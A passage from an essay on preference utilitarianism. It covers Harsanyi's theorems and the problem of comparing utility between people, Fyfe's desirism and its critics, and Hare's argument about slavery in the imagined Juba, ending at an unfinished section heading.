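Hare, like Mill and Sidgwick, took it for granted that one should add preferences together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for this step. Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem considers a fixed group of people and lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions for the theorem.

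1. Each person's ranking of the lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.
2. The overall ranking, from morally better to morally worse, obeys those axioms too.
3. If everyone ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the overall ranking does the same. If, in addition, someone ranks it strictly higher, so does the overall ranking. (Economists call this a Pareto condition.)

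From these it follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

$$V(p) = \sum_i a_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x), \qquad a_i > 0$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of outcome *x* under lottery *p*, *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the utility of that outcome for person *i*, and *a*ᵢ is that person's weight. Harsanyi took the individual rankings to be people's preferences, while Greaves takes them to rank what is better for each person. On a desire theory of well-being, these rankings are the same.

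The utilities come from choices between gambles. A person's best outcome has the value 1 and their worst has the value 0. If the person is indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7. Unlike a ranking, these numbers show how much more a person wants one thing than another.

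A small example shows why the three conditions require adding up utilities. Suppose outcome *X* gives me a utility of 1 and you 0, *Y* gives me 0 and you 1, and *Z* gives each of us 0.5. A coin toss between *X* and *Y* gives each of us an expected utility of 0.5, so we are both indifferent between the toss and *Z*. By the third condition, the toss and *Z* are equally good overall. By the second, the value of the toss is halfway between the values of *X* and *Y*, so the value of *Z* must be too. Someone who thinks *Z* is better than both *X* and *Y* because it is more equal cannot accept all three conditions. Egalitarians usually reject the third. People who think tossing a coin is fairer than choosing *X* or *Y* outright have a reason to reject the second.

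The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the example, all three conditions would still hold if *X* had an overall value of 1 and *Y* a value of 100, so that your preferences counted a hundred times as much as mine. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism, whereas preference utilitarians want everyone to count equally. Others have tried to get equal weights by adding a condition of anonymity, on which it makes no difference who is who. But equal weights mean something only if a unit on my scale is as large as a unit on yours, and the theorem provides no way to compare the units.

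There is also a dispute about what the utilities measure. If I am indifferent between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 or nothing, then £40 has half the utility of £100 for me. That might be because I want the first £40 as much as the next £60, or because I dislike gambling. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi never showed that these utilities match the amounts of well-being that utilitarians want to add. Greaves calls this objection "a semantic storm in a teacup", because the word "well-being" did not refer to any exact quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise in this way. Her reply answers the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities, but if she is right, the "strength" that preference utilitarians weigh is partly a matter of definition, and a different definition could change which act counts as best.

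Harsanyi offered a second argument, which he thought did yield equal weights. Suppose someone must choose between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the society they choose. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which in this case is the average of everyone's utilities. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that this conclusion follows "without any additional ethical postulates". Rawls used a similar device but concluded that the chooser would look to the position of the worst off. Harsanyi's argument also shares the weakness that Nagel found in Hare's, because treating every position as equally likely is itself a way of being impartial. It also requires different people's utilities to be on the same scale so that the chooser can average them.

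### Comparing one person's desires with another's

People compare the strength of others' desires all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Answering this requires comparing how much each friend would gain from the ticket, not how happy each one is. Utilitarianism also requires comparing gains and losses, whereas a theory such as Rawls's, if stated in terms of utility, would need to compare how well off people are.

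To compare the strength of our preferences, Hare has me imagine trading places with you. I ask what I would prefer if I were about to be put in your position with your preferences, which serves, in Hare's words, "to reduce comparisons between other people's preferences to comparisons between our own". Most people probably make these comparisons this way. As a way of measuring strength, however, the method is circular, because I imagine your situation correctly only if I give your preference its true strength, which is what I was trying to find out. The evidence of how strong a preference is can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which I feel like doing something but, for no compelling reason, fail to do it, while you do the same thing without having felt any desire beforehand. It may be impossible to say which of us wanted it more.

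Harsanyi's own proposal tries to make the exchange less dependent on imagination. People differ in what they get out of the same resources because of their genes, education and experience. List all these characteristics of person *i* as *R*ᵢ, and *i*'s resources as *A*ᵢ. Then one function should give everyone's utility:

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)$$

Since *R*ᵢ contains everything that makes people differ, *V* is the same for everybody. Harsanyi calls *V* an extended utility function because it applies to combinations of circumstances and personalities. Preferences between such combinations are called extended preferences. For example, you might prefer being a contented monk with a monk's tastes to being a frustrated millionaire with a millionaire's tastes.

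Harsanyi admits that we know very little about *V* and must expect to make serious mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. He adds, reasonably, that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. But psychological laws alone may not provide a common unit for comparing the strength of people's desires. They might predict every choice the monk and the millionaire would make, including every gamble they would accept, and still be consistent with two different views about which of them wants things more strongly.

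In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing utility between people by using a unit from the nineteenth-century economist F. Y. Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If this unit counts the same for everyone, happiness can be added up across people. The unit is less useful for desires, since a desire can be satisfied without the person noticing anything.

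### Setting everyone's scale by a rule

Another approach is to choose a rule that puts everyone on the same scale. The simplest, the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst option the value 0 and their best the value 1. Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical. One such rule gives the worst option 0 and makes each person's values add up to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, favour dividing each person's values by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around their average. They mostly discuss comparing rival moral theories, but think their arguments are relevant to comparing people too.

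Suppose Nadia and Owen must choose one of four options. The first two rows give their own values, and the other rows give the totals under each rule.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Owen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with each range set to 1 | 1 | **1.1** | 1 | 0 |
| Total after dividing by standard deviations | **2.38** | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Total with each person's values adding up to 1 | **0.91** | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 |

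The ranges are equal, so the zero-one rule adds the first two rows and favours B. The standard deviation is about 0.42 for Nadia's values and 0.5 for Owen's. Dividing by these gives A a total of 1/0.42, or about 2.38, and B a total of 0.1/0.42 + 1/0.5, or about 2.24, so this method favours A even though nobody's preferences have changed. If wrongness consists in failing to choose the option that best satisfies preferences, choosing B is right under the zero-one rule but wrong when values are divided by their standard deviations.

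The two rules disagree because Owen's and Nadia's values are distributed differently. Owen's fall into two clusters, two options he likes and two he doesn't, which gives them a large standard deviation for their range. Nadia cares almost entirely about one option. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the zero-one rule gives too much influence to preferences like Owen's because it uses only the values of the best and worst options.

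Their main argument for the standard deviation is geometrical. If there are four options, the values a person assigns them are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the result, so a natural measure of a person's influence is the distance from their point to the nearest point of complete indifference. In ordinary geometry that distance depends only on the standard deviation, so equal standard deviations give everyone equal influence. But another way of measuring distance supports the zero-one rule, so the authors recommend the standard deviation only tentatively. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of their collaborators, describes the project as having in a certain sense failed.

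The post also points out that any such rule makes the result depend on irrelevant alternatives, unless it ignores unanimous preferences or always follows one person's preferences. In Nadia and Owen's case, option D is worthless to both of them, but removing it changes the result. The standard deviations become about 0.45 and 0.47, the totals become 2.22 for A and 2.34 for B, and B wins. Whether it is wrong to choose B would therefore depend on whether a plan that nobody wants is still available.

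MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by setting the scale across all the decisions a person might face, instead of separately for each one. They concede this is much harder to apply, because you would need to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options.

A deeper worry is that preference utilitarians want to count equally strong preferences equally, which may not mean giving each person an equal say. Someone who cares passionately about everything has stronger preferences than someone who is mildly interested in everything, but a rule that equalises their scales treats them alike. We can't use such a rule to find out who cares more, though it might be a fair way to reach a compromise, particularly if there is no fact about who does.

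### When the scale makes no difference

The best reply to all this is that most moral questions are too lopsided for the choice of scale to matter. In the example, A beats B whenever Nadia's unit counts for more than about 1.11 of Owen's, so a small change in the scale reverses the result. Few real decisions are so close. Suppose that a landlord wants with strength 5 to replace a house with a car park, and the four people who live there each want with strength 20 to stay. Evicting them fulfils desires totalling 5 and thwarts desires totalling 80. To justify it, the landlord's desires would have to count at more than sixteen times the rate of everyone else's. You don't need a precise theory of comparison to rule that out. Harsanyi similarly accepts that he may be unable to tell whether admirers of some very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it greatly or are deceiving themselves, but says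 that very few personal or political decisions depend on comparisons as hard as that. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) develops a formal compromise between theories that assume exact comparisons and theories that allow none.

This reply is convincing as long as the rough comparisons come first. Setting everyone's scale within a single decision would discard those comparisons. Suppose five motorists would each quite like a parking space and four residents are desperate to keep their home. With only two options, the zero-one rule gives each person a 1 for the option they prefer and a 0 for the other, so the car park wins by 5 to 4. Dividing by standard deviations gives the same verdict, because it also makes the gap between the two options the same size for everyone. The case is lopsided in the residents' favour only because we already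 believe that losing a home matters more to people than parking, and it is better to rely on that belief than on either rule.

Rough comparisons help less when many people want something slightly and a few want the opposite badly. If 50,000 people would mildly enjoy a festival and 400 residents would hate the noise, holding the festival is wrong only if the average resident's aversion is more than 125 times as strong as the average visitor's desire to go. It could easily be 50 or 300 times as strong, and nobody has a good way to tell.

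## What if desires are judged instead of acts?

A follower of Alonzo Fyfe's desirism would decide about the festival by asking which desires people have reason to encourage in each other, such as a love of music or a concern for the neighbours' sleep, and then what someone with those desires would do. They would not add up the desires on each side. Fyfe is an American writer who developed the theory mostly on a blog. He first called it desire utilitarianism, which his post *Desirism and history of moral philosophy* (2012) describes as "an older version of desirism".

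### From wanting something to calling an act wrong

In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, Fyfe (2012) starts from what one person wants and ends with what everyone has reason to praise or condemn.

1. Albert wants to be married to Kate. This gives him a reason to bring about a state of affairs in which he is.
2. If giving somebody else a certain desire would help, Albert has a reason to give them that desire, just as a person who needs $25,000 for a car has a reason to get $25,000.
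3. Some desires are malleable. Praise and reward strengthen desires, while condemnation and punishment strengthen aversions.
4. Nearly everyone has reason to promote certain desires in everyone else. These include a desire to help people in need and aversions to lying, killing and breaking promises.

A good desire is one that people generally have many strong reasons to promote because it tends to fulfil other desires, while a bad desire tends to thwart them. An act is wrong if a person with good desires would not do it.

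All this assumes that desires are the only reasons for action that exist. The Desirism Wiki dismisses divine commands, intrinsic values and categorical imperatives as unreal. Fyfe still thinks moral claims can be objectively true. He says moral facts are facts about how malleable desires relate to other desires, much as the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, is a fact about how two bodies are related and not a property of either one.

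Fyfe (2012), in *Desirism*, illustrates the idea with two imaginary creatures. Alph's only desire is to gather stones, and once all the stones are in a pile he has nothing left to gather. Betty has no desires, but Alph can inject her with a desire either to gather stones or to scatter them. He has reason to choose scattering, because then he will always have stones to gather. Betty doesn't need to care about Alph, since acting on her own desire to scatter stones lets him fulfill his. In real life, people use praise and blame instead of injections to change each other's desires.

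When a reader asked how anyone could calculate which desires to promote, Fyfe replied that a precise answer is unnecessary. He compared the task to estimating the total in a few dozen bank accounts by looking at the largest ones.

### Why Fyfe denies that satisfaction is the goal

Fyfe distinguishes desires *that* satisfy other desires from desires *to* satisfy them, and says readers confuse the two when they take desirism, as they often do, to require satisfying as many desires as possible. Parents who want a healthy child are aiming at the child's health, not at satisfying a desire. On this view nothing has value unless somebody wants it, so the general satisfaction of desires matters only to people who happen to want it. Fyfe tells anyone who asks why they should care about other people's desires that perhaps they shouldn't.

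Preference utilitarians disagree, because they think everyone's preferences count equally, whoever is deciding. The two theories can also disagree about acts. Suppose executing the innocent suspect really would satisfy more preferences than letting the mob riot. Singer's comparative test makes the execution right, and Hare's archangel would agree, though Hare would want a real sheriff to refuse. For Fyfe, however many preferences the execution would satisfy, it is wrong if people have strong reasons to promote an aversion to killing the innocent, because someone with that aversion would refuse to carry it out.

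Some critics doubt that the difference is large. In *Desire Utilitarianism*, a forum debate that RyanCarey (2008) started, Arepo argued that if praise and blame are the best means of fulfilling desires, preference utilitarians will recommend them too, and that if other means work better, it would be arbitrary to prefer praise and blame. Another participant, faithlessgod, who supported Fyfe, replied that the theory doesn't restrict anyone to praising and blaming, but conceded that Hare's version would be "pretty much the same" in application. Hare had written that a wise educator would discourage sadistic desires because satisfying them interferes with satisfying preferences as a whole.

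The theories are similar, but Hare's educator is trying to satisfy everyone's preferences, while Fyfe's ordinary people are pursuing their own ends. The theories should therefore lead to different judgments about a desire that serves most people's own ends but is terrible for somebody else.

The most similar academic work is *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976), by the American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams, which judges motives by their usefulness. In Adams's example, Jack loves the cathedral at Chartres so much that he stays all day, misses his dinner and has to drive at night, which he hates. It would have been better to leave earlier. But if he had cared less about the cathedral and more about spending his time usefully, he would have enjoyed the visit much less. Adams concluded that the best motives can lead to acts that are not the best, and he accepted this conflict rather than redefining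 right action. Fyfe, by contrast, makes the rightness of acts depend on desires, so Jack does nothing wrong if people have no reason to discourage a love of art as strong as his. Fyfe also rejects overall utility, Adams's standard for judging motives.

Fyfe argued that the earlier version of his theory did not collapse into judging each act by its results. Rule utilitarians have trouble explaining why anyone should keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. Fyfe suggests thinking of the rules as desires written into the brain. People always act on their strongest desires, so someone with the best desires cannot break the rule, and nobody ought to do what they can't. But by the same reasoning, a thief who wants your wallet badly enough can't refrain from taking it, so it would be false that he ought to refrain. Fyfe could reply that the thief might have had better desires. That would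 separate the two cases, but only by relying on the definition of a wrong act, which the argument was meant to support.

### Excuses, negligence and blame

Desirism gives a good account of excuses. Fyfe (2012), in *Why Should I Accept Desirism?*, says that an excuse blocks the inference from an apparently wrong act to the conclusion that the agent lacked good desires. Suppose you promised to meet a friend and didn't turn up. Your absence shows something about how much you care about keeping promises if you stayed at home to watch television, but not if a car had knocked you off your bicycle. Fyfe explains the criminal law's requirement of a guilty mind (*mens rea*) in the same way.

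This account also fits negligence. A builder who forgets to secure scaffolding doesn't want to hurt anyone, but a person with a strong enough aversion to hurting people would have checked it. The builder acts wrongly because he lacks that aversion, even if the scaffolding stays up and nobody's desires are thwarted.

Fyfe separates obligatory acts from merely permitted ones by asking what would happen if everybody had the same sentiment. We have reason to want everyone to be averse to theft, so refraining from theft is obligatory. Becoming a dentist is permitted but not required, because we have no reason to want everyone to desire it.

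Blame, on this account, is a way of changing what people want, and it can have a point even if circumstances control behaviour more than character does. Fyfe (2017), in *Praise, Blame, and Matters of Character*, considers two people who give more money when they smell baking bread. One gives $5 without the smell and $10 with it, while the other gives $10 and $20. The smell influences both of them, but the second is still more generous, and people still have reason to praise generosity. The theory also separates whether an act is wrong from whether blaming anyone for it would do any good. If a hermit tortures an animal and nobody ever finds out, no one can change him by condemning him, but the act is still wrong because a person with good desires would not have done it.

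### A majority that wants to torment a minority

Suppose that 90 people each want, with strength 2, to see 10 others tormented, and that each of the 10 wants, with strength 10, to be left alone. Tormenting them fulfils desires totalling 180 and thwarts desires totalling 100, for a balance of +80. Leaving them alone has a balance of −80. If we go by these totals alone, the majority should go ahead.

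Fyfe's supporter Martin Freedman thinks that judging desires avoids this. In *The Problem with Utilitarianism* (2008), he compares a world where the majority wants to torment the minority with a world where nobody does, counting only the effects on *other* desires. If nobody has the desire, the 10 get what they want and nobody loses. If the majority has it and acts on it, the 10 are thwarted. The desire is therefore bad, no matter how many people have it or suffer from it. Freedman adds that this requires no special rule to exclude preferences about other people's lives, a rule that would also exclude charitable wishes.

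But Fyfe also says that good desires are the ones people have reason to promote, and that test gives a different answer here. Suppose a newcomer arrives with no feelings about the minority. If she learns to enjoy tormenting them, the 90 gain an ally. Their desires give them reasons totalling 180 to encourage her, while the 10 have only 100 to discourage her. If desires are the only reasons, people on the whole have more reason to promote cruelty in her. Freedman considers what would happen if everyone lost the desire, but the desire itself gives the majority a reason to keep it.

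Fyfe (2016), in *A Desire to Thwart the Desires of a Minority*, replies to a reader who raised a version of this objection. Fyfe argues that the majority's desire to thwart the minority is contingent, so we can ask what reasons anyone has to preserve it. The minority and their friends have reasons to condemn it. More importantly, people can harm each other in so many ways, from fraud to war, that everyone has strong reasons to promote a general aversion to thwarting others.

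This could change the result. Suppose each of the 90 also wants, with strength 10, to be safe from cruelty, for a total of 900. If tolerating the torment puts even a tenth of that at risk, it adds 90 to the reasons against, which then outweigh the reasons in favor by 190 to 180. The reply depends on cruelty being hard to confine to its original victims. That is often true, but it depends on psychology and could turn out otherwise.

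Fyfe has two further answers for a critic who insists on the example. The first is that a critic who rules out criticising the majority's desire begs the question by assuming that the desire is morally neutral. This seems mistaken, because the critic assumes only that the majority has the desire, and then asks what desirism implies about it. The second answer concerns a majority who are always kind to each other, so that their cruelty never harms them. Fyfe says that they would not be human but something like aliens from Proxima Centauri, and that we humans would still have reason to condemn them. But we can imagine human beings who are kind to their neighbours and cruel to outsiders.

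He is more candid in an earlier post, collected with *Irrational Desires* (2010), about a powerful group that benefits from a desire that harms a powerless group. Fyfe says that if the powerful have no reason to care, what they should do is "a worthless question", because they won't change. "Should" is a word in *our* language that we use to condemn what we have reason to condemn, and we have reason to condemn people who ignore the powerless, since we may be powerless one day. This explains why outsiders would call the torment wrong, but it gives the tormentors no reason to stop. If there were no outsiders, the theory implies that the victims would have reason to condemn the torment but the majority would not.

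### Which desire should go?

Slavery raises a problem even if we ignore how many people are on each side. A slaveholder wants to own a slave, and the slave wants to be free. Removing either desire would end the conflict. Each desire thwarts the other, so we cannot tell which one is bad just by asking whether it thwarts another desire.

In the 2008 forum debate, DanielLC made a related point about changing desires to suit the world. The example was shutting everyone in small, brightly lit cages until they came to love vast dark spaces, which the universe has plenty of.

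There may be more slaves than slaveholders, and the slaves probably want freedom more than the slaveholders want slaves. But if we broke the tie this way, enough slaveholders could change the verdict. Freedman introduced his comparison to keep the verdict from depending on facts like these.

Another possibility is to change whichever desire is easier to change. In *Irrational Desires*, Fyfe says that when desires conflict, it makes no sense to try to give up fixed ones, and that people should change the easiest of the malleable ones first. The desire to own slaves looks learned, since many people grow up without it, while the wish not to live under someone else's control seems harder to change. That favours changing the slaveholder's desire. But this is a poor reason for the verdict, because how easily a desire can be changed matters for what will work but doesn't show who is in the wrong.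 If slaveholders' desires were hard to change and a cheap drug could make slaves docile, the same principle would favour drugging the slaves.

A better reply is that freedom serves many other desires. An enslaved woman wants to keep her family together and to avoid being beaten, and she would still want these things even if she stopped wanting freedom for its own sake. The slaveholder's other desires are easier to meet without slavery than hers are without freedom, because he can hire someone to bring in the harvest. The strengths in the table are invented: 3 for owning a slave, 4 for the harvest, 5 for freedom, 6 for keeping the family together and 6 for avoiding beatings.

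| Change | Result | Fulfilled | Thwarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | slavery continues | 7 | 17 |
| He loses the desire to own a slave | she goes free and he hires workers | 21 | 0 |
| She loses the desire for freedom | slavery continues | 7 | 12 |
| She loses all three of her desires | slavery continues | 7 | 0 |

This breaks the tie between the desire to own slaves and the desire for freedom. Removing the desire to own slaves leaves nothing thwarted, but removing the desire for freedom still leaves desires of strength 12 thwarted. This seems a good answer for human beings as they are, because slavery interferes with almost everything a person might want.

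The last row is harder. If someone conditioned the woman to want nothing that slavery denies her, no desires would remain thwarted, just as if the slaveholder had changed. Freeing her still fulfils more desires, by 21 to 7, but Fyfe can't appeal to that total if satisfaction isn't the goal. He could say instead that she has reason *now* to resist the conditioning, because her wish to keep her family together will help do that only while she has the wish. That's true, but the slaveholder has the same kind of reason to keep his desire. To decide between them, we have to weigh the present strengths of their reasons, 17 against 3, and with enough slaveholders the majority problem returns. Also, once the conditioning is complete, she no longer has any reason to want it undone.

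### Judging desires by other desires

If good desires are those that fulfil other desires, some of those other desires may themselves be bad. In the comments on *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, Fyfe acknowledges that people call this circular and answers that it is a "feedback loop". His definition is not circular, because it defines a good desire in terms of desires, not *good* desires, and a desire counts as a reason simply because someone has it. People can assess each desire against all the others, change some of them, and then assess again.

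But feedback can also reinforce a desire instead of correcting it. If most people want to keep a minority down, each person's hostility helps to fulfil the others' desire, so people have reason to teach that hostility to their children. The same hostility would be condemned and die out in a community where hardly anyone wanted this. Either pattern could sustain itself, so which desires count as good would depend on which were common in the community at the start. Fyfe has to hope that people's other desires, such as the desire for their own safety, will push every community in the same direction.

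A commenter on the same post, Eli Horowitz, thought the theory contained nothing normative. Horowitz distinguished a motivating reason, which moves someone, from a normative reason, which would move anyone who understood morality and wanted to be moral. In basketball, you may badly want to jump as soon as your opponent fakes a shot, but jumping is still bad play. Fyfe replied that it is bad only because players want to win, and that the only "should" is the one that relates means to ends. This is probably the deepest disagreement between Fyfe and his critics. If Fyfe is right, a cruel person with no desires that count against cruelty is not overlooking any reason to stop. Fyfe accepts this in Betty's case, saying she would be right to see no reason to care about Alph's desires.

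### How people received the theory

The philosopher Richard Chappell, an early sympathiser, set out Fyfe's view in *An Analysis of Value* (2004). On this view, every value claim has four parts: the thing being evaluated, the desires it is judged by, whether it affects them directly or as a means, and whether it fulfils or thwarts them. To call someone ill, for example, is to judge the working of their body or mind by their own desires, so a condition that only other people dislike is not an illness. Chappell found the analysis "powerful and flexible" but a little vague, asked readers for counterexamples, and left its application to morality for another time. *Desire Utilitarianism Versus Secular Benevolism* (2023), a reader's notes from 2008 on Fyfe's essay collection *A Better Place*, describes the theory as very similar to the reader's own philosophy.

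Desirism's best-known supporter was Luke Muehlhauser, a blogger who made a podcast about it with Fyfe. The podcast ended before they had explained the whole theory. Muehlhauser later said that desirism was still more accurate and useful than many ways of talking about morality, but less clear than the approach he had since adopted.

Others complained that desirism was unclear. *What Is Desirism?* (2011), a summary by an outside blogger, says that Fyfe's views had changed significantly and that nobody had kept a definitive statement of them up to date. Muehlhauser commented that a revised version of the summary got some central parts right, while another commenter was "eternally confused" about what desirists mean by "good". The reader who had raised the cruel-majority objection accepted Fyfe's reply but suggested defining a good desire more clearly, as one that would fulfil more desires than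 it thwarts if everybody had it. Academic philosophers have written almost nothing about desirism, so most of its critics have been blog readers and forum members.

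## Does the weighing of desires condemn slavery?

Critics of utilitarianism often say that it would justify slavery if slavery satisfied enough people. The same objection applies to any theory on which the weighing of desires determines what is wrong. Slaveholders want unpaid labour and other people want the cheap goods it produces, and nothing in the theory guarantees that the desires of the enslaved will outweigh theirs. R. M. Hare replied in *What is Wrong with Slavery* (1979) that slavery in the real world causes far too much misery to be right, but he conceded that we can imagine circumstances in which it would be right not to abolish it.

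Hare wrote that he could condemn slavery with more feeling than most people, "having in a manner of speaking been a slave". Liberties' *The Ps, the Qs, and the War* quotes this sentence, and its writer remembers wondering how a comfortable Oxford don could dare to say this. According to A. W. Price's British Academy memoir of Hare (2004), the Japanese captured Hare when Singapore fell in February 1942. They marched him up the River Kwai with other officers and made them work as labourers on the railway from Siam to Burma. He spent eight months there, out of three and a half years in captivity. He rarely mentioned it, except when critics assumed he had led a sheltered life.

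Price also quotes an unpublished paper that Hare wrote a few years after the war. In it, Hare imagines himself as an interpreter in a prison camp, trying to persuade the Japanese commander not to send sick men out to work on the railway. He asks the commander to picture what each choice will do to the men, rather than appealing to moral intuitions. After that, he says, "I can only leave him to choose". Hare's essay on slavery also bases its case against slavery on what it does to people.

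### Juba and Camaica

Hare treats slavery as a legal status. Stephen Clark summarises Hare's definition in *Slaves and Citizens* (1985), a reply to the essay. Slaves have only the rights, if any, that the law gives them, have no part in making that law, and cannot appeal to it against their owners. Cruelty is not part of the definition, so a slave could be treated well. A prisoner of war is not quite a slave in this sense, since nobody owns him, which may be why Hare wrote "in a manner of speaking".

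Hare then describes two imaginary self-governing Caribbean islands. Juba keeps its slave plantations, but a benevolent elite runs them for the good of all and bans cruel punishments. The workers are still slaves, because the state can tell them where to live and what work to do. On neighbouring Camaica everyone is free, but the government is inefficient and most people are destitute. Camaicans regularly try to get into Juba to become slaves.

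Hare concludes that it would be right not to abolish slavery in Juba. To see why, suppose each Juban wants food and safety with strength 8 and wants not to be owned with strength 5.

| What Juba does | Food and safety (8) | Having no owner (5) | Balance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps slavery | fulfilled | thwarted | +3 |
| Abolishes slavery and becomes like Camaica | thwarted | fulfilled | −3 |
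| Abolishes slavery and stays prosperous | fulfilled | fulfilled | +13 |

Keeping slavery is best only if the Jubans cannot free the slaves and hire them to do the same work. Hare's story rules out that option by making the state's power over labour the source of Juba's prosperity. If it were available, a preference utilitarian would have to tell the Jubans to take it. A test that requires only a positive balance of fulfilled over thwarted desires would still permit slavery in that case, because slavery's balance is +3. This is another reason to prefer a test that compares alternatives.

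The Camaicans try to become slaves because they want to eat and have no other way to get food. Like the woman who wanted snow only for the skiing, they want slavery only for the food, and theorists usually don't count desires of that kind. Someone who fed them without owning them would satisfy them better.

Hare's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. In the forum discussion *Slavery and Utilitarianism*, natcphd (2013), the philosopher Nathaniel Coleman, distinguishes introducing slavery where it doesn't exist from maintaining it where it does. Juba is an example of maintaining it. Coleman planned to show that the classical utilitarians had discussed both, since John Stuart Mill considered introducing slavery and Jeremy Bentham considered maintaining it. The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff had written that neither seemed to recognise that utilitarianism could require slavery.

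### Why Hare thinks real slavery is wrong

Nobody has found a real society like Juba, and Hare thinks that human nature makes one very unlikely. People with that much power over others would probably stop treating them humanely, and their own moral sense would gradually decay until the system lost whatever advantages it had. Hare therefore holds that slavery is wrong because in practice it generally increases misery, not because it violates fundamental human rights. He accepts that this leaves utilitarianism "exposed to the facts", as natcphd quotes him. A utilitarian can know that slavery is wrong only from history and other observation of its effects.

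Hare writes of misery here, although his theory counts thwarted preferences. The two usually coincided for enslaved people, because what made them miserable, such as whippings and the loss of their children, was also what they most wanted to avoid. Misery and thwarted preferences would differ for someone who had come to accept being a slave.

History supports Hare's claim about human nature. In 1852, for example, Alabama adopted a slave code a little like Juba's. Roberts-Thomson (2008), in *An Explanation of the Injustice of Slavery*, reports that it prohibited killing slaves or punishing them cruelly, and required owners to provide enough food, clothing and health care. The authorities very rarely enforced these rules, partly because slaves could not testify against white people. When the authorities did enforce them, it was often because one white man had damaged another's slaves. Hare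 defines slaves as lacking a right of appeal, and without one, good laws did little for them.

Owners had a financial reason to keep slaves alive, but it gave slaves little protection. One slaveholder remarked in 1849 that slaves had become too expensive to work to death, so owners should make them last as long as possible. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, compare this restraint to the care people take with a machine or a mule that might break down. They also report that enslaved infants, who were worth little to owners but a great deal to their parents, died at twice the national rate.

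### A rule without exceptions

Hare nevertheless thinks that ordinary people should condemn slavery without exception, because he separates firm everyday principles from the critical thinking used to select them. Suppose people adopted the rule "slavery is wrong unless the slaves are better off as slaves". If they applied it accurately, they would condemn every actual case of slavery but not the imaginary case of Juba. But slaveholders would also apply the rule, and they would have every motive to think that their own plantations qualified as exceptions.

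Something like this happened in the American South. In *Cannibals All!* (1857), the pro-slavery writer George Fitzhugh argued that slaves were better off than free wage labourers, and others made similar arguments. A flat prohibition on slavery leaves such people less room to argue for it. The prohibition also has almost no drawbacks, because the cases in which it would give the wrong answer don't seem to arise.

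Hare can therefore explain why our horror at Juba doesn't refute his theory. We learned to hate slavery from real slavery, and it is good that we did. If the horror persists when someone stipulates that the slaves are well treated, that shows only that we have learned the rule thoroughly. I think this explains the feeling well, but it doesn't settle whether the feeling is correct. Natcphd separates Hare's case for having the intuition that slavery is wrong from his case for its truth. His case for having the intuition can succeed even if slavery is not always wrong, and by his own reasoning it is not wrong in Juba.

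Natcphd finds in the essay a second argument that the intuition is true: slavery treats the equal interests of free and enslaved people unequally. That is a fair complaint about slaveholders, who gave their slaves' interests hardly any weight. But it doesn't apply to Juba, because the calculation above counts the slaves' desires in full and still favours keeping them enslaved.

### Replies to Hare

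Clark's reply draws on anarchist and libertarian writers such as Peter Kropotkin and Lysander Spooner. He points out that Camaica is poor because its government is inefficient, not because its people have chosen to live without one. The example therefore compares an unusually good slave society with an unusually bad free one, so we can learn little about slavery and freedom in general from a preference for Juba. Hare could answer that he needs only one possible case.

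Clark also puts "slaves" and "masters" in inverted commas when he describes Juba, and it is reasonable to wonder whether the words fit. Many people who were not slaves, including the subjects of every absolute monarch, have lived under laws they had no part in making. Clark cites the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's story of a slave whose conditions improve by stages until he is one voter among thousands of joint masters. Nozick asks when he stopped being a slave. The Jubans may be at one of those stages. If they are closer to the subjects of a strict but kindly state, Hare has shown that such a state can be better than destitution, which is much less surprising. The more he does to make the Jubans recognisably slaves, for instance by denying them any appeal against an owner who beats them, the harder it is to believe that they are better off.

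Roberts-Thomson's dissertation, *Slavery, Equality, and Justice* (2010), rejects several explanations of why slavery is unjust because they cannot identify every case as unjust. He considers explanations based on lost freedom, lost self-respect and alienation, but Hare's account would fail the same test, because Hare deliberately allows an exception. Roberts-Thomson's own view is that slaves cannot both respect themselves and feel at home in a society that treats them as inferiors. In *Law, Freedom, and Slavery* (2021), Neoh argues that slavery is wrong because it denies slaves the good of law. Either explanation could apply to Juba even if its people are well fed.

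There are few other replies. Coleman complains that most political philosophers have said little of substance about slavery since abolition. In the forum discussion, the participant utilitymonster suggested that prominent utilitarians might have failed to explain why slavery was wrong even though their theory condemned it. He thought that American slavery was wrong by utilitarian standards, and that nothing like it would be right in any realistically foreseeable circumstances. Coleman doubted both claims. Another participant, Hedonic Treader, lost patience with the question and compared it to asking for a deep analysis of whether rape causes more pain than pleasure.

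That impatience is understandable, but Hare said that utilitarians must use the facts to show that slavery is wrong, and his essay is mainly a philosophical argument. Economists have recently tried to measure what slavery cost enslaved people.

### What slavery cost the enslaved

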